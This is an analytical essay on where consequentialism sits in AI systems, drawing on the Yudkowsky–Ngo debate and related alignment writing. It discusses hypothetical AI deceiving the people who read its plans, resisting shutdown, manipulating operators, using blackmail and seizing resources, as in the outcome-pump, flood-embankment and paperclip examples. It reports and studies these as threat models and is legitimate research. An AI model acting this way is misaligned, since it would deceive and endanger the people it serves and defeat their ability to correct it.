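# Consequentialism in AI systems: in the plan, in the cognition, or in the path through time

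## What consequentialism means when said of a machine

In writing about artificial intelligence, consequentialism means selecting outputs by the outcomes they lead to. A chess program that plays a move because it leads to a won game is a consequentialist in this sense, and so is a route planner that picks a road because it gets the driver to the airport sooner. Some AI safety researchers expect the worst behaviour of very capable systems, such as deceiving their developers or resisting shutdown, to grow out of this one property. They disagree about whether the property belongs to the plan a system puts out, the computation that produced the plan, or the course of events that follows.

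In ethics, consequentialism is the view that normative properties depend only on consequences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*. The most prominent version holds that an act's moral rightness depends only on the consequences of the act or of something related to it, such as its motive. Calling a machine consequentialist is instead a claim about how its outputs come about, and doesn't imply moral approval. The encyclopedia's example of an absurd theory, on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, still counts as consequentialist ethics. A machine that chose actions to increase the number of goats in Texas would likewise be consequentialist in the AI sense, whether or not anyone thought more goats were a good thing. A person can also believe that only outcomes make an act right and still live by habits and promises, because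 they think constant calculation tends to turn out badly.

Ethics supplies one distinction worth keeping, between the consequences an agent foresees and those that actually occur. A machine's outputs might be selected because of either.

### Choosing by forecast

The strictest reading of the term is a procedure with four steps:

1. Generate some plans.
2. Predict what each plan would lead to.
3. Evaluate those predictions.
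4. Carry out the plan that comes out best.

A *plan* here is a description of actions that would lead to a given outcome if someone or something carried them out in a given situation. The system picks the plan x with the largest value of Σ p(o | x) · U(o), summed over outcomes o, where p(o | x) is the probability it assigns to o if x is carried out and U(o) is the score of o. Real programs rarely separate generating plans from scoring them. A chess program, for example, uses its early evaluations to decide which lines of play to extend. Considering candidates, scoring them and keeping the best is called *search*.

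In *Consequentialist cognition*, an article for the AI alignment reference site Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines consequentialist reasoning as doing X because it is forecast to lead to a preferred outcome Y. His example is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that wants only more paperclips. People often argue that such a machine would try to make itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky points out that this argument assumes the machine can forecast the results of improving itself and of not improving itself, that it forecasts more paperclips if it does, that it ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips, and that it outputs the action it predicts will lead to more. The argument fails without the first assumption, for example, because a machine that cannot foresee the effects of rewriting its own code has no reason to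 rewrite it for the sake of paperclips.

A ranking of outcomes is enough only when the forecasts are certain. Suppose a courier prefers arriving in five minutes to arriving in twenty, and arriving in twenty to losing the parcel. The courier can't tell from that ranking alone whether to take a shortcut with a one-in-ten chance of losing the parcel. The courier also needs numbers for how much better each outcome is, which is why Yudkowsky adds that a coherent agent facing uncertainty needs a utility function, the U in the formula above.

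A planner can also work backward from the outcome it wants. In backward chaining, it works out what would bring about that outcome, then what would bring *that* about, until it reaches something it can do now. Yudkowsky describes an animal experiment of this kind in *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, a 2007 essay and an early source for the AI sense of "consequentialism". An experimenter locks food in a transparent box, puts the key in a second transparent box, the key to that one in a third, and so on through five boxes. A second chain of five boxes leads to no food. A chimpanzee then chooses between two keys, one for each chain. Chimpanzees can learn to choose correctly, which requires linking the food back through every box to the key at hand.

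Many ordinary programs are consequentialists over a narrow domain. A chess engine that searches far ahead selects moves by their expected results on the board, and its calculations include nothing beyond the board. People can plan across domains. They can choose a chess move to win a game, win the game to win a tournament, and use the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. Yudkowsky considers this cross-domain ability a critical part of human intelligence, and an artificial system that had it would start to be a consequentialist about the real world.

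Yudkowsky also describes how strong consequentialists look from outside. Someone watching a far better chess player can be surer that the player will win than of any particular move. A weak program might tend to move its pawns, but in a very strong one no such habit takes priority over winning. A reader of the article objected by imagining two superhuman programs, one that attacks like Mikhail Tal and one that defends like Tigran Petrosian, whose styles an expert could tell apart. Yudkowsky's claim still holds if the styles only break ties between moves that win equally well, but it is wrong if the attacking program ever gives up a win in order to attack.

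### Genes and habits

Everything described so far involves forecasts. Much of what looks purposeful in nature arose without them, which Yudkowsky calls *pseudoconsequentialism*. It is fair to say that a spider's web is there because it catches prey the spider can eat, but natural selection has no model of the world and makes no forecasts. Over millions of years it kept the DNA that had already built reproducing organisms, and the result resembles a design chosen for its future effects.

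The 2007 essay describes one such chain. A squirrel eats a nut, digests it, stores some of the calories as fat, lives through the winter on the fat, mates, and has offspring months later. No squirrel can imagine that sequence, but natural selection still exploits it because selection works through the actual consequences. This takes millions of years and billions of animal deaths.

Reinforcement is quicker. An animal repeats what earlier brought a reward, so it needs a calorie sensor and a way to strengthen the habits that trigger the sensor, but it doesn't need a model of digestion. Yudkowsky's related essay *Thou Art Godshatter* places reinforcement learning millions of years before the explicit consequentialism of early humans. The Arbital article gives the examples of a rat that has learned a maze and repeats the turns that led to food last time, and a program that learns the video game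 Pong by repeating whatever won before, possibly without any model of what moving the paddle does.

Systems shaped by past results depend on the world staying as it was. Selection fitted human genes to an ancestral environment without birth control, and the genes did not adjust when people began to use it. An animal that learned to eat whatever is rich in calories may keep doing so when food is no longer scarce. A system that forecasts the results of its actions with an accurate model could adjust at once in either case.

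Modern neural networks raise the same issue because of how developers train them. A network contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training by *gradient descent*, a program measures the network's error on some examples, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce that error, makes the changes, and repeats. This procedure selects parameters that give good outputs but doesn't specify how the network arrives at them. A trained network might store answers, much as the rat stores turns, or it might search. Yudkowsky worries that hard enough optimisation tends to produce networks that search, as natural selection eventually produced humans.

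We need two more terms to distinguish these possibilities. A system's *cognition* is the computation that turns its inputs into outputs, whether or not the system is conscious. Its *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, however the system implements that rule. For example, one program can multiply two numbers while another looks up the product in a table. If the table includes every pair of numbers the programs could be given, they have the same policy but different cognition.

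The safety worry comes from *instrumental convergence*, the claim that the same means, such as resources and staying switched on, serve many different goals. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and a machine that proves theorems both need electricity. The article *Instrumental convergence* gives a more exact version. If a simple rule sorts strategies into two classes, and the best policy for most compactly describable goals falls in the same class, that class is a convergent instrumental strategy. Yudkowsky holds that this kind of reasoning generally needs at least pseudoconsequentialism, which is some link from outcomes back to outputs through forecasts or past selection.

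### The dispute of 2021

The prefix "pseudo" suggests that real consequentialism requires a mind that forecasts. Yudkowsky later argued for a broader meaning. In September 2021, he and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, debated the difficulty of AI alignment in written chats moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI. In the transcript, published that November, MIRI glosses Yudkowsky's "consequentialism" as a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output".

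In the transcript, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the question using the example of a planning system that only writes its plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky said that the work itself is consequentialist, whatever does it. Ngo saw a difference between making such plans and directly pursuing a goal in one's actual situation. Yudkowsky also asked readers not to present any one reply as his main argument, because what he says depends on what the other person doubts. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* later returns to the question of when AI systems show consequentialism at all.

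Yudkowsky's most abstract description of the problem uses two functions. R maps an input to its result, and S scores that result. The task is to find an input x that makes S(R(x)) high. This description leaves open what finds x and whether anything that finds it has to represent R or S internally.

It also leaves room for three answers about where consequentialism is located. The first is that it belongs to the plan, because a plan describes how to reach an outcome. The second is that it belongs to the cognition, so the same plan can come from a consequentialist system or from one that is not. The third is that it belongs to the *path through time*, or trajectory, which is the sequence of states the world goes through once outputs take effect. Yudkowsky sometimes uses "plan" and "path through time" interchangeably in conversation, but they differ because a plan can exist without being carried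 out.

### A parcel and four machines

A robot has to carry a parcel from a depot to a customer's door. It meets three junctions and turns left or right at each, so there are eight possible plans. When the bridge on the route is open, only left-left-right gets the parcel to the door. When the bridge is closed, a ferry runs instead, and only right-left-right works. The robot takes its plan from one of four machines.

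Machine A has a street map, which a surveyor updates every morning. It simulates all eight plans on the map and outputs the one that ends at the door.

Machine B has a table with one plan for an open bridge and another for a closed bridge. It checks whether the bridge is open and copies out the matching plan.

Machine C outputs random turns, and time rewinds until the parcel arrives. It is modeled on the Outcome Pump in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. (More loosely, an *outcome pump* is anything that reliably makes a particular outcome happen, whatever its mechanism.) Since one plan in eight works, Machine C needs eight attempts on average, and only the last remains in history.

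Machine D always emits left-left-right.

On a third kind of day, the bridge is open, but roadworks block the usual route. Whoever wrote B's table did not foresee the roadworks. The road crew has opened a diversion, and only right-right-left now reaches the door.

| Day | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C | Machine D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge open | left-left-right, arrives | left-left-right, arrives | left-left-right, arrives | left-left-right, arrives |
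| Bridge closed | right-left-right, arrives | right-left-right, arrives | right-left-right, arrives | left-left-right, fails |
| Roadworks | right-right-left, arrives | left-left-right, fails | right-right-left, arrives | left-left-right, fails |

Machine A succeeds on the third day because the surveyor's map is up to date. With last week's map, it would send the robot into the roadworks, as B does. Machine C has no map to go out of date, because it gets the result of each attempt from the actual streets.

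Someone who watched only on a day when the bridge was open would see the same plan and the same path from every machine. The machines differ in what they would have done in situations that did not occur, called *counterfactuals*. If the bridge had been closed that morning, D would have failed, and if there had been roadworks, B would have failed as well.

Which of the four machines are consequentialists? Only A forecasts anything, though whoever wrote B's table may have run A's simulation twice and copied down the answers. C has no representation of where the customer lives, but it delivers every time. When the bridge is open, D produces the same plan as A, turn for turn.

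## Consequentialism as a property of the plan

If consequentialism is a property of plans, it makes no difference that Machine C, which rewinds time until the parcel arrives, has no concept of a parcel. Like Machine A, it outputs a sequence of turns that ends at the customer's door. Yudkowsky took this view in his conversation with Ngo and used a time machine to explain it.

### The work and the time machine

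Ngo and Yudkowsky had been discussing the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see, which recognises objects without obviously searching for anything. Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about which plans it outputs, just as the visual cortex can be about which objects it recognises. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for water that isn't wet. When people follow the system's plans, they end up at outcomes that score highly on some measure. He said the consequentialism comes from "the work you're trying to do", and that a material system with no cognition could do the same work.

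Ngo might have answered that the system only looks for plans its readers will approve. Yudkowsky pointed out that approval is also an outcome, so a system that selects for it is still searching for paths to an outcome. He also considered plans that lead to no high-scoring outcome, and replied that someone who had no use for outcomes could lie on the ground and twitch at random. Anyone who would prefer a different result already ranks outcomes, and a plan can serve that ranking.

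He had tried for years to get people to picture the paperclip maximizer as a malfunctioning, mindless time machine that outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. If building nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and it would be true even if nobody had ever built a paperclip maximizer. The time machine would output the instructions for those nanomachines without wanting anything.

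Yudkowsky told Ngo that the idea came from an unpublished story of his about time travel. History in the story had to be consistent, so events had to lead back to their own starting point. The people who built the time machine died, though no character had to want them dead. They died because, if they had lived, they would not have let the traveller go back or kept the loop open long enough.

A time machine is more powerful than any AI could be. It could pick the winning ticket in a truly random lottery, whereas a superintelligence would have to rig the draw. Yudkowsky used the comparison because people tend to imagine a superintelligence with the blind spots of a fictional character. He argued that if a person can see a way to get a certain number of paperclips, we should expect a superintelligence to get at least that many.

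"The work" here means finding the plan. Yudkowsky joked that he could write a one-line program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. The output is a plan of sorts, and it is perfectly safe because the program did nothing to work out how to save the world. Yudkowsky thought the danger came from how hard a system has to work to find a plan.

### How the Outcome Pump chooses

The Outcome Pump, the time machine in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, can reset time until a specified event happens, and its user can also give each outcome its own reset probability. If an outcome o has ordinary probability p(o) and reset probability r(o), history ends in o with a probability proportional to p(o) · (1 − r(o)). In Yudkowsky's example, a fair coin has a 99% reset probability for heads and 1% for tails, which makes tails 99 times as likely as heads.

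In the essay, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is trapped inside. The pump can't process English, so he identifies her with a photograph and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and any history in which someone presses it is almost certain to be reset. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him. From outside, this looks like a machine defending itself against being switched off, although the pump has no model of itself.

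The user could forbid explosions, but then his mother might fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe. In a note added in May 2024, he explains that the essay is about how much information it takes to specify human values and doesn't claim that an AI would be unable to understand them.

The formula also shows when the pump is dangerous. Suppose that without the pump, firefighters would have one chance in ten of carrying the mother out, and a gas explosion would have one chance in ten million of throwing her out. If the user asks only that she be outside within twenty minutes, both events have the same reset probability, so the firefighters remain a million times as likely as the explosion. The explosion becomes likelier only if the user rewards distance steeply enough to overcome those odds, or if ordinary rescues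 were almost impossible. Even a mindless search therefore starts from the ordinary odds of events. It becomes more dangerous the harder it pushes against those odds, and a machine that always seeks more paperclips pushes against them very hard.

### The argument in premises

Yudkowsky answered Ngo's questions as they came up and didn't set out a numbered argument. When Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, drafted a summary that called the reasoning Yudkowsky's "main argument", Yudkowsky asked him to change the phrase, as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* records. With that caution, the replies can be reconstructed like this:

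1. Very few of the plans that anyone could write would achieve a hard aim.
2. The plans that would achieve it have to cope with obstacles along the way.
3. Most of those plans gather resources and resist interference, because both help with almost any hard aim.
4. These are facts about the world, and they hold whoever or whatever writes the plan.
5. So the danger doesn't depend on the writer.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. One parcel route in eight works when the bridge is open, so Machine D can find one by luck. If the route had a hundred junctions and only one sequence of turns worked, a random guess would succeed about once in 10^30 tries. Anything that reliably supplied the right sequence would have to get it from some selection process, such as a forecast, a long history of trial and error, or a time machine. A working plan for a hard aim is therefore good evidence of a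 search, but not of what kind of search it was.

### Asking an oracle to cure cancer

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Raymond Arnold, a writer on the forum LessWrong, tried to explain it in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Arnold first guessed that Yudkowsky was worried about unwanted optimisers forming inside a carefully trained network. Wentworth said Arnold was still missing something and changed the example to an oracle, a system that only answers questions.

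Wentworth considers a list of all the plans that would cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work, without discussing an agent that chooses from it. He expects most of the plans to involve consequentialist reasoning and to acquire resources in ways that conflict with human values. His reason is that human values take much more information to describe than consequentialism does, so a plan that happens to respect those values has to get many more details right.

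Arnold doubts that a researcher screening the oracle's plans could always spot the bad ones, and expects that the researcher would have to read a great many to find a good one. Wentworth thinks people imagine asking for a hundred plans and finding half of them reasonable. Arnold also wonders whether training the oracle to give plans that seem reasonable would make things worse, since some might only seem that way.

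Rob Bensinger of MIRI removed the oracle as well. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he imagined drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write in a formal language, weighted by length. We know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as running a fast emulation of a whole human brain on a computer. Bensinger argues that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. Achieving something so hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could also do many other dangerous things, and a plan is more likely to succeed if it also collects resources and removes threats. Human bodies, food and air are resources, and humans could threaten the plan by building a rival AI.

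Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are harmless, but he thinks the vast majority are not. He says our intuitions mislead us because nearly every impressive plan we have seen came from humans, who have similar values and ways of thinking. That seems right, but it also means we have no sample of the plans he is describing, so his claim has to rest on the general case for instrumental convergence.

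### Plans that meet surprises

A 2024 report, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, defends the second premise using large scientific projects. Nobody can list the steps for curing cancer as they could for baking a cake, so we have to describe the task by its outcome. New obstacles will turn up on the way, and each may need a new strategy. Machine B failed on the day of the roadworks because its table had no entry for such an obstacle. The strategies that succeed need have nothing in common except that they still lead to the outcome.

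In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Nate Soares argued that a complete plan for a series of biology experiments would need a branch for every possible result. Its writer would have to work out in advance what each result would mean, including the results that never occur. Even chess is too complicated to plan this way. Another commenter tried to script a game against the world-class player Magnus Carlsen by following common replies through a well-known opening, and estimated that the script would last six moves only about 20% of the time.

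Soares's point is that a reasoner compresses a plan. "Do the experiment and work out what to do next" is short because it leaves the work for later. He expects an oracle facing a hard enough problem to do one of four things:

- find no plan
- run out of memory and time
- propose a plan that involves running a reasoner
- ask for new observations at every step and return one action at a time

Someone has to make the reasoner safe in the third case and the oracle safe in the fourth. Soares allows that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to find a cure for cancer without any of this.

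This supports the second premise but is a problem for the idea that consequentialism belongs to the plan. If the plan for a very hard aim includes a reasoner, we can't predict what will happen from the plan alone. We also need to know how the reasoner makes its choices, which is a question about cognition.

### From a grandmaster to the galaxy

Ngo replied to *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* by applying its argument about curing cancer to other tasks. His full list, in order, was beating a chess grandmaster, writing a Shakespeare-level poem, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the USA, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. He thought the argument clearly failed for chess, very likely failed for the poem, and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis.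 He was willing to concede that it held for taking over the galaxy. But the argument has the same structure for every task, so something else has to explain whether it holds for curing cancer.

Humans need a lot of agency to cure cancer, but Ngo doesn't think it follows that AI systems would too. Humans are badly optimised for many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why machines beat us so easily at chess. Perhaps systems much less agentic than us could also be better than us at curing cancer.

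One commenter said the risk depends on how hard the task is and how entangled it is with the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while starting a large company is both hard and entangled. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level. Another commenter proposed the test case of a company that has to sell a real product in an established industry with lots of competitors. On this view, it isn't a big step from outwitting competitors to realising that one could outwit people in general. This is plausible, but it means the threshold depends on what the task involves, and nobody in the exchange claimed to know exactly where it lies.

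Other replies argued that even chess isn't safe. An oracle looking for the plan most likely to beat the grandmaster might advise the player to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went, because the grandmaster had an affair there and would rather lose than have it revealed. Ngo agreed that a highly agentic system would do the task better, but claimed that a system can do it very well without being highly agentic, so selecting for very good performance need not produce a highly agentic system.

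I think Ngo is right about chess. Blackmail ranks highest only if the search continues after finding a very good way to win and can consider actions beyond the board. The third premise is much stronger when a search pursues even the smallest gains in reliability, or when ordinary methods can't achieve the aim. It may or may not hold for the tasks in the middle of Ngo's list.

Yudkowsky had already made a similar concession when he and Ngo discussed a machine that proves the ABC Conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He said that memorising many shallow patterns and searching deeply might be enough. When Ngo asked what separates human-level chess players from human-level colonisers of the galaxy, Yudkowsky replied that part of the answer is generality, which comes from being able to learn new domains. Humans learned to fly into space even though natural selection never trained them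 to do it.

### What "most plans" means

A claim about what most plans do depends on how the plans are weighted. Suppose 1,000 plans would achieve some aim, and 990 of them seize resources by force while the other ten are harmless. If every plan is equally likely, a plan drawn from the list is harmless 1% of the time. Now suppose the system generating the plans is 1,000 times as likely to produce any given harmless plan as any given harmful one. The ten harmless plans then have a combined weight of 10,000, against 990 for the harmful ones, so a plan drawn from the same list is harmless about 91% of the time.

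A bias of that size isn't always enough:

| Harmless share of working plans | No bias | Bias of 1,000 to 1 | Bias of 10 billion to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 91% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.00000001% | 0.00001% | 50% |

Even 91% would be a poor safety record. If ten people each carried out one independently drawn plan from that generator, the chance that all ten plans were harmless would be about 39%.

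Bensinger's weighting by length also affects the result. Another commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* pointed out that any plan to build a powerful consequentialist and give it the problem has a counterpart that directly does whatever the consequentialist would have done. The direct plan may be far longer. If each extra bit halves a plan's weight, a direct plan 30 bits longer gets about a billionth of the original plan's weight. Wentworth's claim is then more convincing as a claim about most *simple* plans that work.

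The available actions also affect how likely a working plan is to involve gaining influence over the world. One commenter compared two systems that try to cure cancer, one by choosing a chemical mixture to inject and the other by writing a program that runs on a server. A mixture could contain nanobots that seize power and then do medical research, but this would need a huge number of parts to fit together, so such mixtures are probably rare among those that work. A more ordinary worry is that a mixture would kill both the cancer and the patient. The program has no direct way to reach a patient, so it has to gain some influence over the world before it can treat anyone.

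Training adjusts a network that then produces plans, rather than drawing plans from a list. A comment on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* suggests that training is better modeled as a random draw from all the simple networks that score well. Whether those networks mostly produce harmful plans is a different question from whether most working plans are harmful.

### Whether a good filter would be enough

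Another commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* doubted that rarity matters much. Finding a one-in-a-hundred plan takes about 7 bits of selection, and a one-in-ten-billion plan takes about 33. If people can tell good plans from bad ones, developers can train a network to imitate their judgements and then use it to guide the search. The commenter thought existing methods could easily supply 33 bits.

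Someone objected that a careful judgement might take ten hours, so checking a hundred million plans to find one good example would take roughly 100,000 years. The first commenter replied that people don't need to wait for a perfect example. Researchers have taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like a backflip, and comparing bad plans could help in the same way. The objector was not convinced, arguing that it is hard to build a self-driving car that never crashes even though it is easy to tell whether one has crashed.

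Mistakes in the filter matter more as harmless plans get rarer. Suppose a filter passes every harmless plan and wrongly passes one harmful plan in a million. If one plan in a hundred is harmless, about 10,000 harmless plans get through for each harmful one. If one in ten billion is harmless, about 10,000 harmful plans get through for each harmless one. Adding a second, independent filter of the same quality would change that to about 100 harmless plans for each harmful one. But two filters are likely to miss some of the same harmful plans, especially if both learned from the same people.

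### Does the writer matter?

The fourth premise can be true while the fifth is false. If the same people carry out exactly the same plan in the same situation, it doesn't matter who wrote it. But usually we have to judge a plan before we know where it leads, and then we need

P(harm | writer) = Σ P(plan | writer) · P(harm | plan),

summed over all the plans. The fourth premise is about the second factor, the chance that a given plan does harm. The writer determines the first factor, the chance of getting that plan at all. A kind and competent surgeon and a random draw could both produce the same treatment, but we have good reason to be more worried about the random draw.

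Yudkowsky drew a related distinction in his public exchange with Ngo, which Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce. He said we should ask how we know that a real system comes close to the abstraction of consequentialism, rather than ask for proof that the abstraction is powerful. He compared the request for proof to asking Newton to prove that calculus is powerful. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense, because he doubted that it was defined well enough to use for predictions. Applied to plans, Yudkowsky's question is which ones a particular system is likely to produce.

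In the piece for MIRI, Bensinger answers that machine learning is on track to produce something closer to randomly drawn plans than to the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses. He thinks human plans are comparatively safe because of a lot of complicated machinery in the human brain, which training doesn't reproduce. He doesn't think training on human writing solves this, because a system can model people without being like them, just as a weather model doesn't have to be a cloud.

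Suppose human raters reward plans that look harmless. This favours plans that *are* harmless as long as the raters can follow every step. Once they can't, a harmful plan that looks harmless gets the same reward as a harmless one, so the ratings no longer favour the harmless plan. A preference that the network learned from simpler plans might still carry over. Bensinger expects little help from this, because almost everything we would want from a system doing new science lies outside what it met in training. I don't think the argument about plans can settle whether the preference carries over, since that depends on how trained networks generalise, and the record of 2026 systems is better evidence.

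Ngo hoped that training could improve the odds. He and Yudkowsky considered a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanomachines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. To be safe, it would have to spend so little time on this that it never finished the thought. This answers the 1% case well, but it leaves open whether training could push the share far lower.

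### What the plan is aimed at

Shah accepted more of the argument than Ngo did. In his comments on the debate, he agreed with Yudkowsky that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning, and he called such reasoning a major reason for concern. But he thought it was dangerous only to the extent that it was aimed at a bad goal, and that there was a non-trivial chance it would be aimed at a good enough goal without much work on alignment.

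Which plans belong on the list depends on the aim. A plan that kills everyone succeeds if the aim is only that nobody has cancer, but fails if the aim also requires that people stay alive and free. Plans for the second aim may still involve gathering resources, since a hospital needs money and electricity, but not in ways that kill or enslave people. The third premise can therefore be true of a good aim without the danger following from it.

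The burning building example shows why this may be hard to arrange. Each condition the user adds rules out one disaster and leaves others, so a goal that is nearly right can still allow terrible plans. Shah is betting that a trained system could acquire a good enough goal without anyone writing out all the conditions.

Yudkowsky complains that optimism of this kind is generally too abstract, so people imagine a helpful AI doing different tasks depending on the question. They imagine it handing over complete recipes for protein factories that build nanotechnology when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem when asked how safe it would be. Shah's objection doesn't depend on this mistake, but to test the objection we would have to pick one task hard enough to matter and say which goal would rule out the harmful ways of doing it.

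## Systems that write plans but do not carry them out

Machine A, the parcel planner with the street map, doesn't need a robot. If it is connected to a printer, it prints left-left-right for anyone who asks. If it is given a map of the city as it stood in 1950, it prints a route that would have reached the door then, although nobody can follow it today. Ngo used this kind of system, a *hypothetical planner*, to test Yudkowsky's claim that the consequentialism is in the work rather than in whatever does it.

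### Reporting a plan and choosing what to say

In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo describes a system that takes a situation and a goal and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. He then supposes that its users give it a situation they aren't in. The plan is consequentialist in the sense that it would achieve the goal if someone used it in that situation, but Ngo distinguishes this from an agent that tries to achieve goals in the situation it is actually in. He later describes consequentialism as problem-solving skill plus the use of that skill to choose actions that achieve goals. A system that reports the best plan has the skill, but it uses the skill to choose its actions only if it picks its words for what they will bring about.

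The difference shows up in what each system scores. For a goal G, the planner scores a plan x by

P(G | someone carries out x in situation s),

while a system that chooses its words for their effects scores an output y by

P(G | the system prints y in the actual world).

Suppose a town wants to avoid flooding. The most effective plan is to build a higher embankment, which means demolishing twenty houses. A drainage channel would work less well but upset fewer people. If the town rejects the advice, it will flood.

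| Output | Works if followed | Town follows it | Town stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embankment, described honestly | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Channel, described honestly | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Embankment, with the houses hidden in an appendix | 90% | 95% | 86% |

The planner uses only the first column of numbers, so it recommends the embankment and gains nothing by hiding the houses. The other system uses the last column and hides them. The two kinds of system Ngo distinguishes therefore behave differently, and the planner has one less reason to deceive its readers.

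But a plan can include deception. If the planner's input includes the town's residents and their likely objections, the highest-scoring plan may have a step in which the mayor lies to them, and the planner would describe that step honestly.

### One line of code away

Yudkowsky accepted that a true hypothetical planner is a coherent idea. He said it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", because it wouldn't be optimising our universe. He doubted that training would produce one. Natural selection optimised for genetic fitness but produced humans, who don't explicitly pursue it, so training on hypothetical situations might produce a system that doesn't care only about them. Even a system that cared only about hypothetical situations might write a plan that would kill or corrupt its operators in the imagined situation, and that plan could do the same to its real operators.

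Anyone can also type the real situation into the planner. Yudkowsky argued that the planner then becomes the dangerous consequentialist without any change inside it, such as acquiring drives or starting to care about something. Machine A, for example, runs the same program on this morning's map as on the map from 1950.

He is right that the capability is the same, but somebody still has to supply the real situation, so how safe the planner is depends partly on who has access to it. When Shah summarised Ngo as saying that people would carry out only the good plans, Ngo replied that plenty of humans would be willing to use narrow AI systems in ways that could destroy the world.

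Soares, who was moderating, expected some readers to object that even with the actual world as its input, the planner only outputs descriptions of plans that would work if someone executed them, while the system everyone fears executes them directly. Yudkowsky agreed that this is a difference, but answered that one line of outer shell command would turn the planner into the frightening system, so the planner is liable to be frightening in many of the same ways.

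The people who follow the plan can take the place of that line. Yudkowsky asked why it should matter whether a superintelligence sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or humans read them and retype them into an email, since the same molecules get made either way.

Shah thought the human readers matter more than this. In Shah and Yudkowsky, he argues that a written plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to notice where it leads, so an AI that only states plans must be more intelligent before it becomes dangerous. He thought there was a non-trivial chance that measures like this would be enough until AI could help with a *pivotal act*, meaning something big enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal AI. Yudkowsky rejected even a milder version of the claim. He said that if the plans are meant to be powerful enough for humans to save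 the world with them, having the AI not execute them is no significant improvement. If the plans are too weak to have any inhumanly big consequences, he thought the AI would be no more useful than a rock.

The usefulness of Shah's safeguard depends largely on whether people can understand the plan. It helps a good deal when the plan is three turns on a street map, which anyone can check. Yudkowsky's example is megabytes of instructions for nanomachinery, telling small manipulators how to place trillions of atoms, and he says no human could check what all of it was for. The safeguard is almost no help with a plan like that. The hard question is how much useful work calls for plans that fall between these two.

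Ngo suggested keeping plans readable by training the system to output only a short, high-level description. He saw a plan as having a part that helps whoever executes it and a part that works against them, and he hoped training could make the second part small. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a Good Part and a Bad Part and keeping only the Good Part. He said the AI's internals wouldn't divide that way, because the division is in our description of the system. Ngo agreed that the two parts are neither fundamentally different nor separable, but maintained that one could still be much larger than the other.

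A short plan leaves less room for hidden instructions, but it gives the reader more of the work to do. "Build a factory that makes the vaccine" is easy to check, but it helps only someone who already knows how to build the factory.

People could instead ask for one step at a time, check it, carry it out and report back. Soares's notes on the debate treat this arrangement as a plan too. If a loop of humans and AI reliably reaches a distant target despite surprises, something in it must be correcting its course. He compares a plan that works to a laser that has to refocus in fog and redirect itself around mirrors. Shutting the system down is like scattering the beam, and modifying it is like putting up mirrors, so we would be asking for a plan that overcomes every obstacle except those two. A loop does usefully give people more chances to stop, but they can use those chances only if they can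 recognise a bad step.

### Whether the skills would stay separate

Ngo also thought that training could leave a planner bad at acting. Systems trained mainly to predict and answer questions would lack much of the machinery that humans use to pursue goals, because their training would rarely have required it. He imagined an AI trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be very good at finding patterns in the data but lose track of its task during a month-long run, because its training had never required a long memory.

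Yudkowsky replied with the analogy of a system trained to drive only red cars. It may never drive a blue one, but its skill will be extremely close to a skill at driving blue cars, because the two problems have so much in common. He also mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, was trained on spans of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then worked on spans of about 4,000. Ngo found a tenfold extension unsurprising, but said a hundredfold one would surprise him a little.

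The analogy is most convincing for the change from hypothetical to actual situations, since the two inputs can look identical. It is less convincing for the change from writing a plan to spending a month carrying it out, which takes extra skills, such as keeping track of what has already happened and noticing when a step has failed. A system might have only some of these skills.

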